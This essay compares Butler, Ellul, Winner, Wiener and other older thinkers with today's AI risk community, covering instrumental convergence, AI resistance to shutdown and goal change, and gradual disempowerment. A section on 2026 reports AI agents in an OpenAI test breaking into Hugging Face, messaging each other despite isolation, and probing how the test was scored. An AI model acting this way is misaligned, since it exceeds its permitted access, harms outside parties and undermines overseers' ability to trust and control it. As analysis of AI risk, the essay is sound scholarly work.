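# Earlier philosophy of technology, futurism and today's concern about AI risk: what continues and what is new

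## What is being compared, and what counts as continuity

Concern about AI risk here means the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Since about 2000, a loose community has formed around this concern, with members from effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety research. Philosophers, novelists and forecasters wrote about machines that escape their makers' control long before then, and how much the present concern owes them is disputed. Some readers see a natural continuation of older worries. Others suspect a disguised continuation, in which old hopes and fears return in technical language, and others see a break.

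### The present community

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. A group around the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord chose the name in 2011 for their new umbrella organisation. Effective altruists compare causes by how much harm is at stake, how far extra money or work would reduce it, and how many other people already work on it. At first they gave mostly to projects against global poverty, and they turned towards AI later. Many of them also hold longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists see human extinction as a far greater loss than any ordinary disaster.

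The rationalist community is the network around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, and LessWrong, the website he started in 2009. Its members discuss how human reasoning goes wrong and how to correct it. The community overlaps with effective altruism, though many people belong to only one. AI was a topic from the start, since Yudkowsky had already co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000.

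AI safety is a research field whose members work in universities, companies and government institutes. Some work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. Others test systems for dangerous abilities or draft rules for their use. Many of these researchers have no tie to effective altruism or LessWrong.

In May 2023 scientists and company heads put the common claim into one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell (2023) quote it at the start of *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale harms from AI. The community also fears disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide anything that matters. Most writers have in mind a superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual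 tasks. Critch and Russell add that many less capable systems could do the same harm by interacting, even if none of them went rogue. Members of the community disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are and how soon they might come.

### Three older bodies of thought

Philosophy of technology asks what technology is and what it does to human life. The German geographer Ernst Kapp used the phrase in a book title in 1877, but most of the works relevant to this comparison came after the Second World War. Martin Heidegger argued in a 1954 essay that modern technology is a way of seeing the world in which forests, rivers and finally people appear as stock to order and use. In the same year, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a society in which the search for the most efficient method had become a force that nobody controlled. Günther Anders wrote about the atomic bomb and about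 people's ability to make far more than they can imagine. In the 1970s, Langdon Winner examined the claim that technology as a whole is autonomous, developing by its own logic while society adapts to it, and Hans Jonas based an ethics of responsibility for future generations on the new reach of human power.

From about 1990, many philosophers in the field stopped writing about technology as a single phenomenon. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers promoted this change as an "empirical turn" and urged their colleagues to study how engineers design particular things and how people use them. Peter-Paul Verbeek, for instance, studied how obstetric ultrasound turns the foetus into a patient with measurements and the expectant parents into people who may have a decision to make. Excellent work of this kind need not mention the fate of humanity. So when the AI risk community took shape, its largest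 questions had gone out of fashion among philosophers of technology, and anyone who compares the two has to say which philosophy of technology they mean. For most purposes it is the older one, from Heidegger to Winner.

Futurism covers systematic speculation and forecasting about the long-run future. H. G. Wells called for a science of the future in a 1902 lecture. Between the wars, the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote short books on how biology and engineering might change human beings. After 1945 much of the work moved into institutions, above all the RAND Corporation in California, which began as a research project for the US Air Force. At RAND, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war, and Olaf Helmer and his colleagues developed ways of pooling expert opinion. A later group, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist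 and mathematician Vernor Vinge, expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades. Vinge made "the singularity" the usual name for this event.

Existential risk studies is the youngest of the three and the hardest to separate from the present AI risk community. It studies the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge dissertation in political thought, traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in the early 2000s, though people had thought about extinction long before. Its scholars believed they were nearly alone, and in 2009 Bostrom could count only three serious recent books and one major paper on the topic. Hecker points to post-war writings by Heidegger, Anders and Hannah Arendt on closely related questions, and concludes that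 the worry and the type of response both have precursors, while some of the concepts and methods do look new. Hecker also counts the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the field's institutes. Existential risk studies therefore developed more alongside the AI risk community than before it, and finding the same names in both is weak evidence of continuity.

### Five tests

To say that one idea descends from another, we need evidence that somebody passed it on, not just similar content. Writers who look for forerunners of today's concern about AI risk often infer descent from resemblance alone, so it helps to ask about the two separately.

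| Test | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | Did the earlier and the later writers expect the same thing to happen? | The texts, read whole |
| Same supporting argument | Did they give the same reasons for it? | The steps of each argument, and whether one objection would hit both |
| Documented transmission | Did the later writers get the idea from the earlier ones? | Citations, letters, memoirs, teaching |
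| Shared people or institutions | Did the same persons, societies, journals or funders carry both? | Membership, posts, money |
| Acknowledged ancestry | Do the later writers name the earlier ones as forerunners? | Their own histories and literature reviews |

A case can pass one test for continuity and fail another. Two people may agree that machines will take over but for entirely different reasons, so refuting one person's argument does not refute the other's. A writer may also sincerely acknowledge a forerunner he discovered only after making up his mind, so the acknowledgement is not evidence of where his idea came from.

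Texts often resemble each other without any known influence between them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a paper that Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, read to a Cambridge debating club in about 1867. Marshall imagined a machine with a brain of wheels and bands that learns by association. He added that it might make others like itself, perhaps with small variations, and that those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest, so that natural selection would act on machines. Four years earlier, the English writer Samuel Butler had argued in a New Zealand newspaper that machines evolve. Marshall need not have borrowed from Butler, because Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859, is enough to explain both texts. The two men had also studied at the same Cambridge college, but some years apart,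 so even a shared institution can be weak evidence of influence. Nobody published Marshall's paper until 1994, so the people who designed learning machines in the 1950s can hardly have taken anything from it, despite the resemblance.

Butler himself met this problem twice. Many readers believed that the success of Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race*, published the year before, had led to his own novel *Erewhon, or Over the Range*, and he had to correct them in the preface to the second edition. When George Eliot published a chapter on machines that reproduce and evolve in 1879, Butler thought that she had "cribbed" it from him. Taylor and Dorin think the matter is more complicated. Eliot's narrator, asked where he got such ideas, says that they seem to be flying about in the air.

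Showing that today's concern about AI descends from earlier ideas would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Judging a belief true or false by its origin is the genetic fallacy, a name philosophers usually trace to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The standard illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who reported that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, and the dream is not evidence for or against it. Critics commit the fallacy when they dismiss AI risk because novelists thought of it first, as do people worried about AI when they cite a famous forerunner instead of giving an argument.

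The origins of an idea do matter for judging how much weight to give people's agreement on it. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). A commenter objected that knowing who had an idea first does little to help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied, among other things, that history helps one estimate how often people reach such conclusions independently. If ten people work out the same fear separately, that is some weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, or at least natural. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have all read the same novel, because they may not have reached the idea independently.

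### Samuel Butler

Butler was in his twenties and farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". He argued that machines form a kingdom of their own beside the vegetable and the animal. They develop by descent, as the pocket watch did from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and their usefulness to people determines which survive, as natural selection does among animals. He thought they also improve much faster than animals, and that engineers keep adding to their power of self-regulation, which will be to them what intellect has been to us. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler ended with a call to destroy every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, it proved that our servitude to them had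 already begun.

He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machinery. Three chapters contain *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do it. The fictional professor who wrote it fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine, and wants people to check this change while they still can. In the last of these chapters, which Fineman (1999) posted to an internet mailing list under the title *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, the professor proposes to scrap all the mechanical improvements of the last three hundred years. A second Erewhonian replies that a machine is only an extra limb and man a "machinate mammal".

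Butler argued both sides, and it is hard to say how seriously he meant either. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled an early article that viewed machines differently, apparently the one about limbs, and said that this view led him to the theory in *Life and Habit* (1877). He therefore probably took the idea about limbs further in earnest than the idea of a machine takeover.

Butler partly meets the test of making the same claim. He expected people to lose their supremacy for good, but not to die out. In his letter to *The Press*, he wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off, because the machines would need him to feed them, repair them and help them breed. He added that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without us, a prospect he thought very remote.

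Later readers tend to overlook this part. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, a newsletter piece that compares Butler with Yudkowsky, describes the successors as "hostile creatures", which the letter doesn't support. Muehlhauser lists the letter in his timeline as a case of machine intelligence as an existential risk, and his extract omits the passage about horses and dogs. His label is defensible, since permanent subjection would count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, but Butler imagined humans being well cared for, like domestic animals.

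Butler's supporting argument is mostly different from today's. He reasoned from evolution. Machines have lineages, people select among them, and they were changing fast, so he projected that change forward. The best-known arguments today start from the possibility that people will give a machine a goal and then find that it was the wrong one, which nobody does in Butler's account. Critch and Russell credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in 1960, with the worry about putting the right purpose into a machine, and the statistician I. J. Good with the further threat of rapid self-improvement. One remark in *The Book of the Machines* comes close to Wiener's worry. The professor doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in the moral sense of any machine, but he gives no reason and changes the subject in the next paragraph.

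Butler's reasoning has one close modern parallel, Critch and Russell's story of a "production web". Companies hand their management over to software because those that refuse fall behind, and the automated companies come to trade mostly with one another. Goods get cheaper. The change is so gradual that people cannot organise against it, and by the time they agree that something is wrong, even a well-managed shutdown would bring decades of dislocation and possibly famine. In the chapter that Fineman posted, people also give way little by little in return for better food and clothing at a lower price, and the professor warns that suddenly withdrawing steam power would bring anarchy. The stories differ only in how they end. The companies in the production web no longer need people, and they use up the farmland, water and air that people live on, so Butler's reassurance, which depended on machines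 needing people, no longer holds.

There is good evidence of transmission up to Alan Turing, but little after him. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred listeners to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* for how this would happen. His 1950 paper on whether machines can think also lists Butler's chapters on machines in its bibliography. His mother remembered *Erewhon* as a favourite of his youth and thought it had possibly led him to think about building an intelligent machine.

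Still, the talk takes only the outcome from Butler. The reasons, that machines would not die and could converse with each other, are Turing's own. Butler may have influenced the 1950 paper more deeply. There Turing compared teaching a machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection, much as human use had replaced it in Butler's account. But anyone who knew Darwin could have thought of this, so Butler's influence here is only a possibility.

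The trail from Turing to the present community is harder to follow. In August 1999, Fineman posted Butler's chapter to the list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological progress. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public first came up on that list. But this was rather late, six years after Vinge's essay on the singularity and a year after Bostrom had published on how soon superintelligence might come, and we can't tell from the posting who read it. Butler may have been discussed earlier without leaving a public trace, because the list started in 1991 but was private in its first years, and the public archive goes back only to 1996.

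Butler's influence is plain elsewhere. E. M. Forster acknowledged it, as Taylor and Dorin note, and his story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about the same fear that people will waste away in the care of machines. Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, discussed Butler's 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), and the web essay *darwin among the machines* is by a reader who found the letter through Mumford. Butler is as much a forerunner of technology's critics as of the AI risk community.

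Butler fails the test of shared people and institutions. At the end of his letter he offered the subject to the members of "the Philosophical Society", but no school, journal or research programme came of it. For decades the theme appeared mainly in fiction, from Forster to the American pulp magazines. The nearest thing to a personal tie again involves Turing, whose friend and literary executor P. N. Furbank published a study of Butler in 1948, the year he met Turing.

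Butler passes the test of acknowledged ancestry outright, since people who write about AI risk name him as a predecessor. Taylor and Dorin complained in 2018 that people who debate these matters rarely look back beyond the 1940s, but that was already too harsh on the AI risk community. Critch and Russell begin their historical paragraph with Butler and Karel Čapek, the author of the robot play *R.U.R.* (1920), before turning to Turing, Wiener and Good. They class both men as fiction, although they cite Butler's newspaper letter. The community's wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves and others, also starts with Butler, but it draws on Muehlhauser's timeline and so is not independent of it. More recently, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has shared the letter on social media, according to TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*.

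These tributes were all written after the community already had its arguments. Muehlhauser acknowledged in his reply to the sceptical commenter that he had gone through the old literature partly on the remote chance of finding a good idea he had not seen elsewhere, and that he had not found one.

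## Technology out of control: the system and the single machine

Butler's machines rise to power without any of them planning it, while Turing's become more intelligent through conversation and then take control. People who warn that technology is out of control can mean either kind of process. Some mean that nobody steers technology as a whole, and that millions of individually sensible choices add up to an outcome nobody chose. Others mean that a particular machine pursues a goal against its builders' wishes. A society can have one problem without the other. Even if every machine were perfectly obedient, people would still have to decide where technology as a whole should go, and a disobedient machine could appear in a country that governs its technology well.

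### A system that nobody steers

Ellul published *La technique* in 1954. The English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared ten years later, after the novelist Aldous Huxley had recommended the book to an American research centre. Ellul's term "technique" extends well beyond machines to every method that people have worked out rationally and that gives the most efficient result available at the time, in advertising, sport or administration as well as industry.

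Ellul thought that technique grows by its own logic. Many people each make small improvements, and no single inventor matters much. Each new method also creates problems that require further methods, as cars created traffic that engineers then had to manage. Methods from different fields combine, so the growth speeds up, and Ellul held that a civilisation cannot reverse it. People still make choices, but only in favour of whatever measures as most efficient. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) quotes Ellul's description of man as "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques".

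According to *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul concluded from this that learning to use one technique well matters little, because each has meaning only within the whole, and that only a broad change in our habits or values would help. Some early readers were unconvinced. According to The New Atlantis (2015), the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt blamed Ellul's pessimism on a "diet of printed paper", and Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found the notion of technique too broad. Piel's objection is more serious, because if technique includes every efficient method, almost any event confirms that it is advancing, and it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

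Winner kept Ellul's subject but made the claims easier to check. *Reframing Technocracy* recalls that he asked what governs, rather than the usual political science question of who governs. He wanted to know whether some requirements rule an advanced technological society whoever holds office. He called the milder form of the problem technological drift. People develop many technologies for narrow reasons, and these interact in ways that nobody foresaw. No one controls their combined effects, even though each user controls his own device. Democratic politics copes badly with this, because people organise to defend an interest only once they know it is under threat. By the time they notice pollution or a loss of privacy, they can do little except ask for compensation.

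Winner thought uncertainty about the consequences of action was old, and he quotes Solon of Athens on how nobody can tell where an action will end. But he thought only modern societies count on it. They expect inventions to do more than the inventors planned, since many of the benefits arrive that way, which is why he described unintended consequences as "not not intended". As a result, these societies rarely take precautions against the harms.

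He called a second process reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". His clearest example is the American college entrance examination. It was meant to show how well schools had educated their pupils, but a computer could score only pencil marks in squares. Many pupils then spent most of their final year practising for the test, so the test had begun to determine what counted as an education. Teachers warned the examiners that if the test required no writing, schools would stop valuing writing.

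Large technical systems, such as a power network or an aerospace industry, do this on a bigger scale. Winner lists five ways they secure their own future. They control their markets, and they influence the politicians and regulators who ought to control them. When one mission ends, they look for another, as NASA did after the Moon landings. They create the needs that they serve. They also announce a threat or shortage that only their own expansion can meet. Power companies did the last two at once in the 1970s, spending millions to advertise luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

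Winner counts a system's managers, engineers and customers as part of it, "fully present, acting, and thinking". He does not mean that the system is itself a person or that it runs itself, but that the people running it come to want whatever suits it. He also disagrees with Ellul about the state. Ellul expected technique to end in central control by the government. Winner thinks this does not follow, because large systems often get governments to serve their needs.

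### A machine that turns against its makers

The standard argument about a single machine comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It concludes that machines with very different final goals will tend to seek the same few means, because those means help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, repeats an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers, without any malice towards anyone.

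The argument assumes a machine that has a goal and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. Omohundro defended this premise with economic theory. He argued that a system with circular preferences will waste resources cycling through them, so a system able to improve itself will remove such faults. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theory proves too little. Any behaviour, even a robot's endless twitching, maximises some quantity, so we cannot use the theory to tell whether a system plans towards an outcome in the world. That depends on how people build and train it. Since companies now train agents to work on a task for hours, the premise is easier to accept than it was when Shah wrote.

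Survival comes next. A machine that is switched off cannot pursue its goal, so nearly every goal gives it a reason to stay on. Suppose that switching it off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, being switched off will rank first only one time in four. If staying on offers a hundred outcomes, being switched off will rank first about one time in a hundred. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The argument's weak point is its assumption that goals are random. Developers do not choose goals at random, and a machine whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday has no reason to stay on after that.

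Energy, money and computing power also help with most goals, but they are not always worth the trouble of getting. A machine with a modest goal may already have all it needs, and taking more might provoke people who would otherwise leave it alone. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the whole list of means. Even with goals drawn at random, he found no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. He did find tendencies to prefer choices that leave more choices open later and to keep one's present desires.

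That last result supports the remaining premise, that a machine will resist changes to its goal. If people replace the goal, the old one will probably not be achieved, so the machine should prevent the change if it is to serve the old goal. Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions. An agent may benefit from changing its goals if, for example, others refuse to cooperate with it otherwise. Designers can also try to make accepting correction part of the goal, though nobody knows how to guarantee this.

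Omohundro concluded that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which is weaker than a prediction of takeover. To predict takeover, one must also assume that a machine clever enough to defeat us would never reconsider a foolish goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whom Kasirzadeh cites as critics, think this relies on two different notions of intelligence. General intelligence, the kind that might overpower humanity, would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. Skill at finding means need not include that ability, but it is unclear why a machine with only this skill would surpass us in everything. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a machine may reflect on its goal and keep it, because it can judge the goal only by its own standards.

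Winner's large systems also preserve themselves, gather resources and resist interference. But they change their goals in order to survive, whereas Omohundro's machine survives in order to serve its goal. If machines' goals turned out to shift easily, that would weaken Bostrom's argument but not Winner's. The sociologist Steve Fuller treats the two theories as one in a criticism of Bostrom published by the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He calls Winner's book the canonical account of "runaway technology" and thinks that this tradition handled Bostrom's subject with more sophistication. The lesson he takes from Winner is that people come to want whatever world they think is coming, which can happen without any hostile machine.

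Winner did know at least one computer scientist who wrote about AI, Joseph Weizenbaum, a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom he thanks in his preface for comments on the manuscript. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early program that held conversations, and had since become a critic of his own field. But he worried that people would let computers make decisions that call for human judgment, which is much closer to Winner's theme than to Omohundro's.

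### The unsteered system inside AI safety

For years the best-known writing on AI risk was about the disobedient machine. An influential exception was *Meditations on Moloch*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), which became one of the rationalist community's favourite essays. He imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month. If all the owners run a filter for $300 a month, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off earns $999, and the others are left with $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and once all have done so nobody earns anything. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. He argues that in any competition, those who sacrifice some other value for an advantage will drive out those who refuse, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is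 ahead.

A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, calls him too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are entirely selfish, when 95 per cent selfish would be more accurate. In the fish farm example, 5 per cent concern for others is not enough by itself to keep the filters running. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other owners $999 in total, so he would leave it running only if he gave their losses about 30 per cent of the weight he gives his own. A little goodwill might still be enough for the owners to agree on an inspector, and people do escape many traps this way.

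Alexander is closer to Ellul in his diagnosis than in his remedy. He hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligence powerful enough to end the competition and optimise for human values. A single obedient machine would then bring under control a system that nobody steers. Winner had already dismissed far milder remedies as "one more layer of technique". Neither Winner nor Ellul is among Alexander's main sources, which include Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Alexander takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Winner also quotes Ginsberg, on people "caught in the giant machine", so Alexander may resemble Winner partly because both had read Ginsberg.

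Kasirzadeh brought the idea into academic philosophy by distinguishing two kinds of existential risk. In the decisive kind, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break in through household devices, governments watch everyone, and nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it unable to withstand the next crisis.

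Kasirzadeh's claim is only partly the same as Ellul's. Both describe a process for which no one in particular is to blame. But Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, whereas Ellul feared one that would keep working smoothly, with its members content.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closer to him. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people will matter less as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will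 have less reason to listen to its citizens, and if it supports them out of those taxes, they will depend on it more than before.

In this account, no AI system has to plot anything. Each may do exactly what its user asks, and the result could still be permanent. In the milder version, people remain rich but have no say in where the economy goes. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of dangers, accordingly lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its model, most of the protective measures would come late in the process and would concern how society takes up AI and whether people's needs are met.

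Ellul and Winner would have recognised the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe but disputed their starting point. Like Butler, Kulveit and colleagues treat the need for human labour as a safeguard, which they think AI would remove for the first time. Ellul thought the process was already far advanced in 1954, when factories and offices were full of people. He thought human participation protected nobody, because technique shapes what the participants want. If he was right, a society that satisfies people's wishes may only be satisfying wishes it has produced, so the present is a poor standard for judging the future. On Kulveit and colleagues' view, Ellul raised the alarm too early, because people who could still strike, vote and withhold their money had more power than he thought.

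The two sides also share a weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Ellul also took the growth of technique for granted. Both views would be harder to defend if progress stalled for a long time or the public refused to buy new technology.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues cite Ellul or Winner. Kasirzadeh names Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good as forerunners of the fear of superintelligence, and she draws on the systems theory of Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Jay Forrester for her account of accumulative risk. Kulveit and colleagues point mainly to writers on AI risk. Bostrom's 2002 paper had already listed the slow erosion of human values by "evolutionary development", and Critch and Russell had described their production web. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2015 article by the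 political scientist Allan Dafoe on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Ellul and Winner are standard references in that debate, so some of their ideas may have reached Kulveit and colleagues indirectly, but the documented influences come mostly from the AI risk community.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own inquiry in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents'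 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

This looks like the disobedient machine. The agents did something their makers had not wanted as a means to another end, as instrumental convergence would predict. Omohundro warned in 2008 that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would try to break into other machines. But the incident supports only part of his argument. Information about the scoring is useful to an agent with a score to earn, and seeking it is not evidence that the agent wants to survive, gather resources for their own sake or keep its goal unchanged. Hundreds of agents acted together and some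 500 did not take part, so the incident is closer to Critch and Russell's warning about interacting systems than to Bostrom's single superintelligence. The agents also resemble Winner's pupils, who studied the test instead of the subject, except that nobody first had to corrupt an older and better purpose in the agents.

The other case is about what the laboratories say about one another. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In September its head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to one, giving outside evaluators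 a place inside the company. The other two, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries, need others to agree.

The company is like a fish farmer who would gladly run his filter if the others ran theirs. It is under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and no machine is disobeying anyone. Citing that pressure is also convenient for a company. Winner's fifth pattern was the threat that justifies expansion, and his example was the Department of Defense, which could always discover a "gap" between itself and the enemy when support for new weapons ran low. A laboratory that cites its rivals as the reason to carry on may be reporting a real constraint, defending what it wanted to do anyway, or both. The belief that rivals force a laboratory to carry on can do harm even if it is exaggerated. Technology and Society's *Is the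 AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences".

Some laboratories held back work on their own in 2026, so competition does not rule out every pause. Dafoe's version of determinism allows for this. He holds that people are free to make uncompetitive choices for a while and that competition settles the outcome only in the long run. A two-week pause is therefore little evidence for or against his view. If a leading laboratory stopped for a year and kept its customers, staff and place in the field, that would be evidence against it.

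## Giving a machine the right purpose

If laboratories keep building more capable machines, by choice or because their rivals do, much depends on what they build the machines to do. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, spoke about this at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. The journal *Science* published the lecture the next May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

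### Wiener's warning

Wiener thought newer machines had disproved the comforting popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People had inferred from this belief that a machine must stay under its makers' control and that Butler had been wrong. Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up such things as pieces won and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The IBM program also went back over past games and changed the weights to fit the winning games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

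Such a machine might also work too fast for anyone to correct. Wiener allowed that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall. He argued that if people can't step in, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just a "colorful imitation of it".

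He used W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw* to explain what he meant. A sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants wishes, and a friend of his wishes for £200. Soon an official arrives from the factory where the friend's son works. The machinery has killed the son, and the company, which admits no liability, is sending £200 as a consolation. The father then wishes for his son's return, and when a ghost knocks at the door, he uses his last wish to send it away. His first wish came true exactly as he worded it, but he hadn't thought to add that his son should live, because any human helper would have taken that for granted.

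Wiener also gave examples without magic. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from a war game may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. The danger in the bottle factory has two parts, a wrong purpose and a delay in noticing it. An owner who checked the warehouse every week would lose only a few days' production. There was a similar delay after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI needed a week to discover that its own agents were probably behind it.

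Wiener had held this view for at least ten years. In 1949 he drafted an article for *The New York Times*, which turned it down. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he warned in the draft that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". He names Butler four times in his lecture, so Butler's influence on the scientists who worried about machines did not end with Turing. But Wiener, like Turing, took the outcome from Butler and gave his own reasons for expecting it.

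### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that it has no will (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who disagreed believed in magic or thought human beings were as mechanical as machines.

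Most of this is true, but it doesn't refute Wiener's main point, which doesn't require the bottle factory to have a will. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in could mean either that the program and its data determine everything the machine does, or that the programmer knew what he was putting in. Wiener could accept the first claim but denied the second. Samuel's own program was good evidence for Wiener's view, since Samuel had written the rule for adjusting the weights without knowing which weights would result. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also where Wiener expected the harm to come from, as in Jacobs's story, where the son's death is subsidiary to getting the £200.

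Samuel's objection does hold against one passage of the lecture. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A slave has wishes of his own before anyone enslaves him, and Samuel could fairly ask where a program would get its own. Wiener had been more careful in the early 1950s, when he wrote that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quoted that remark with approval. He also accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and complained, in a draft, that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then, both men had blamed people, but Wiener had also claimed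 that human failings do more damage when a fast machine carries them out.

Samuel's case was stronger for the machines of his own day. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his program never lived up to its publicity and left many people with the false impression that checkers was a solved game. Samuel's (1962) description of the technology in *Artificial Intelligence* as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" was fair. But it was not unusual for Wiener to speak of machines' originality. The historian Mendon-Plasek points out in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that researchers in the 1950s often justified machine learning by its capacity for originality.

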